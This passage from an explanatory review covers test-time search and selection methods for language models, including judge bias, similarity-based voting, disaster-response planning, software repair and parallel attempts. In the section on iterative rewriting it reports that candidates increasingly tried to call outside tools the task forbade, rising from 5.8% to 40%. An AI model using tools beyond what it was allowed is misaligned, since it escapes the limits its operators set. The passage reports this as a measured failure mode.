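With GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2024, this search reached about the same peak accuracy as DeepConf. On 131 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, it beat the better of DeepConf and a search with a trained PRM by ten points, counting the compute used for judging. But each method used its own rule for choosing the final program, so the ten points reflect both pruning and final selection. When Buvanesh and colleagues compared only methods for choosing among complete programs, all of them reached similar peak accuracy on this benchmark.

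Judging solutions side by side can reveal errors that are missed when each is scored alone. On one HMMT problem, 45 of 128 solutions gave the correct answer, 1/576, but 67 wrongly assumed that three positive numbers all had to exceed 1 and gave 576, so a majority vote picks the wrong answer. When one of these wrong solutions was scored alone, it got 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 tries, but when it was scored in groups of four, it got a score of only 1 or 2 in 17 of 20 tries.

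Repeating the judgments helps only up to a point. Let p be the chance that a wrong solution scores at least as high as a correct one. Buvanesh and colleagues split this error into

$$p = p^2 + p(1-p)$$

and call the first term squared bias and the second variance. If the correct solution has the higher average score, averaging more judgments pushes p towards 0. If the wrong one has the higher average, it pushes p towards 1, and the mistake becomes permanent. After 20 rounds of scoring, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. Scoring each partial solution three times instead of once still raised the accuracy of the search by two to six points.

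Using a different model as the judge can remove some of the bias. When GPT-OSS-20B replaced Qwen3.5-4B as the judge of Qwen's complete solutions, accuracy rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on HMMT and from 57.0% to 71.6% on LiveCodeBench. A search that relies on self-evaluation repeats the policy model's biases at every pruning stage, which is a reason to use a separate scorer even though it takes more compute.

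### When there is no answer to count

Majority voting requires an automatic way to check whether two solutions agree. Programs and essays almost never match word for word, so nearly every solution would get only one vote. The search can still run, as it did in the MBPP experiment, but another method would have to replace voting for choosing the final answer.

For code, the natural replacement for voting is to run the candidate programs. A system can discard those that fail the available tests and use a reward model to choose among the rest. It can also run all the candidates on the same inputs and group those with matching outputs, which restores a form of voting. Tests that cover too few cases will still miss some wrong programs.

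For open-ended text, a reward model or a language-model judge can pick one candidate. Hariri and colleagues note that judges tend to favour longer texts and can be swayed by the order in which they see them. Another option keeps the idea of agreement but replaces "same answer" with a measure of similarity u, and returns the candidate with the highest average similarity to the whole set:

$$i^* = \underset{i}{\arg\max}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} u(y_i, y_k)$$

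Suppose three summaries A, B and C have similarities of 0.8 for A and B, 0.7 for A and C, and 0.3 for B and C. Counting each summary's similarity to itself as 1, the averages are 0.83 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.67 for C, so the rule returns A, which has the highest average. If the similarity u is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, the rule is the same as majority voting. It compares every pair, so 128 candidates require 8,128 comparisons, and it can still return a wrong answer that many candidates share.

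A model can also read several candidates and write a new one, then repeat this with the new candidates. Buvanesh and colleagues found that this can spread errors. On LiveCodeBench, raising the pool from 8 to 128 candidates used about 16 times the compute and lowered final accuracy by six points. On one problem, the share of candidates that tried to call outside tools, which the task did not allow, rose from 5.8% of the initial pool to 40% by the last round. Scoring the candidates after each round and keeping the better half nearly eliminated these responses.

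### Planning a workflow

*From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested search on plans for disaster response. Each plan specifies which of 26 tools to use, such as flood mapping or damage assessment, and which later steps use each tool's output. Plans can therefore be compared exactly, and each of the 183 test tasks has a solution checked by experts.

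With GPT-4o-mini, one tree search found a correct plan for 153 tasks, compared with 139 for independent sampling. When Chen and colleagues gave independent sampling the same prompt as the search, it found correct plans for 154. The tree search had actually been producing complete, independent plans, so its advantage came from the prompt. REBASE would need a similar check because it also becomes repeated sampling when the balance temperature is too high.

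Another search combined several ways of extending and revising plans. With Qwen3.5-9B, widening this search raised token use by 54%, from 285,000 to 438,000 per task. The wider search found a correct plan for 150 tasks instead of 147, but returned a correct plan as its final answer for 121 instead of 122.

Chen and colleagues also ran a 40-task pilot of a search that used reward estimates to choose where to expand. It returned a correct plan for 31 tasks, compared with 29 for random expansion and 32 for independent sampling, at similar cost. A third of its descents reached no new part of the tree, often because the search revisited finished plans that had already scored well. REBASE can't fail this way because it never goes back to a finished solution.

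Selection lost far more correct plans than any search gained. Depending on the method, majority voting passed over a correct plan on 18 to 34 of the 183 tasks. Chen and colleagues examined 60 such cases, and in 57 of them the winning plan had a real error, such as the wrong tool. In the other three, the winning plan differed from the correct plan only in the order of independent steps, but the exact comparison treated it as wrong. Across nine sets of candidates, a language-model verifier corrected 90 of the vote's errors but overturned 175 correct decisions.

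Chen and colleagues' results suggest that a better search would add little here until selection improves. They tested neither REBASE nor a PRM trained for this kind of planning, and they do not conclude that adaptive tree search is ineffective.

### Repairing software

*CANOPY* (Jerge and Jana, 2026) reports larger gains on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which a model must fix real issues in software projects. Its search uses lightweight signals, such as running an unfinished patch, to decide which branches should get a resource-intensive check. On 261 issues that would take a person 15 minutes to an hour, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 31.8% with this search and 19.5% with best-of-n, using nine generation calls for each.

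They expected the relative gain to grow on harder issues, and fixed a test plan in advance before running it on all 42 issues rated at one to four hours. With six calls per issue, each method resolved two issues. With nine, the search resolved three and best-of-n resolved two. The prediction failed, probably because the model almost never produced a fix at these budgets, so there were few for the search to find. This matches the pattern in mathematics, where search helps most on problems that are hard but that the model can still solve.

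The gains on the easier issues also call for some caution. The search assumes it can use part of its budget to get a finished solution's true grade, but a developer often has no complete set of tests to supply one. Some baselines are also surprisingly weak. Best-of-n with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 31.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions where guessing gives 25%. A problem with the baseline may explain part of the 36-point lead that Jerge and Jana report there.

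### Parallel attempts with current models

Developers of long-reasoning models have mainly used the extra computation to lengthen a single solution. Hariri and colleagues describe open models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, which learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, and Qwen3, which lets users limit how long it reasons. All of these models can answer without a tree search.

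Several attempts would still help the strongest models if someone could pick the right one. Buvanesh and colleagues cite results from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of command-line tasks. Going from one attempt to the best of five raised the success rate by 13.0 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and by 20.9 points for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, assuming perfect selection. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose among eight of its own attempts on an earlier version of the benchmark, its accuracy levelled off nine points below pass@8, the share of tasks that at least one of eight attempts solves.
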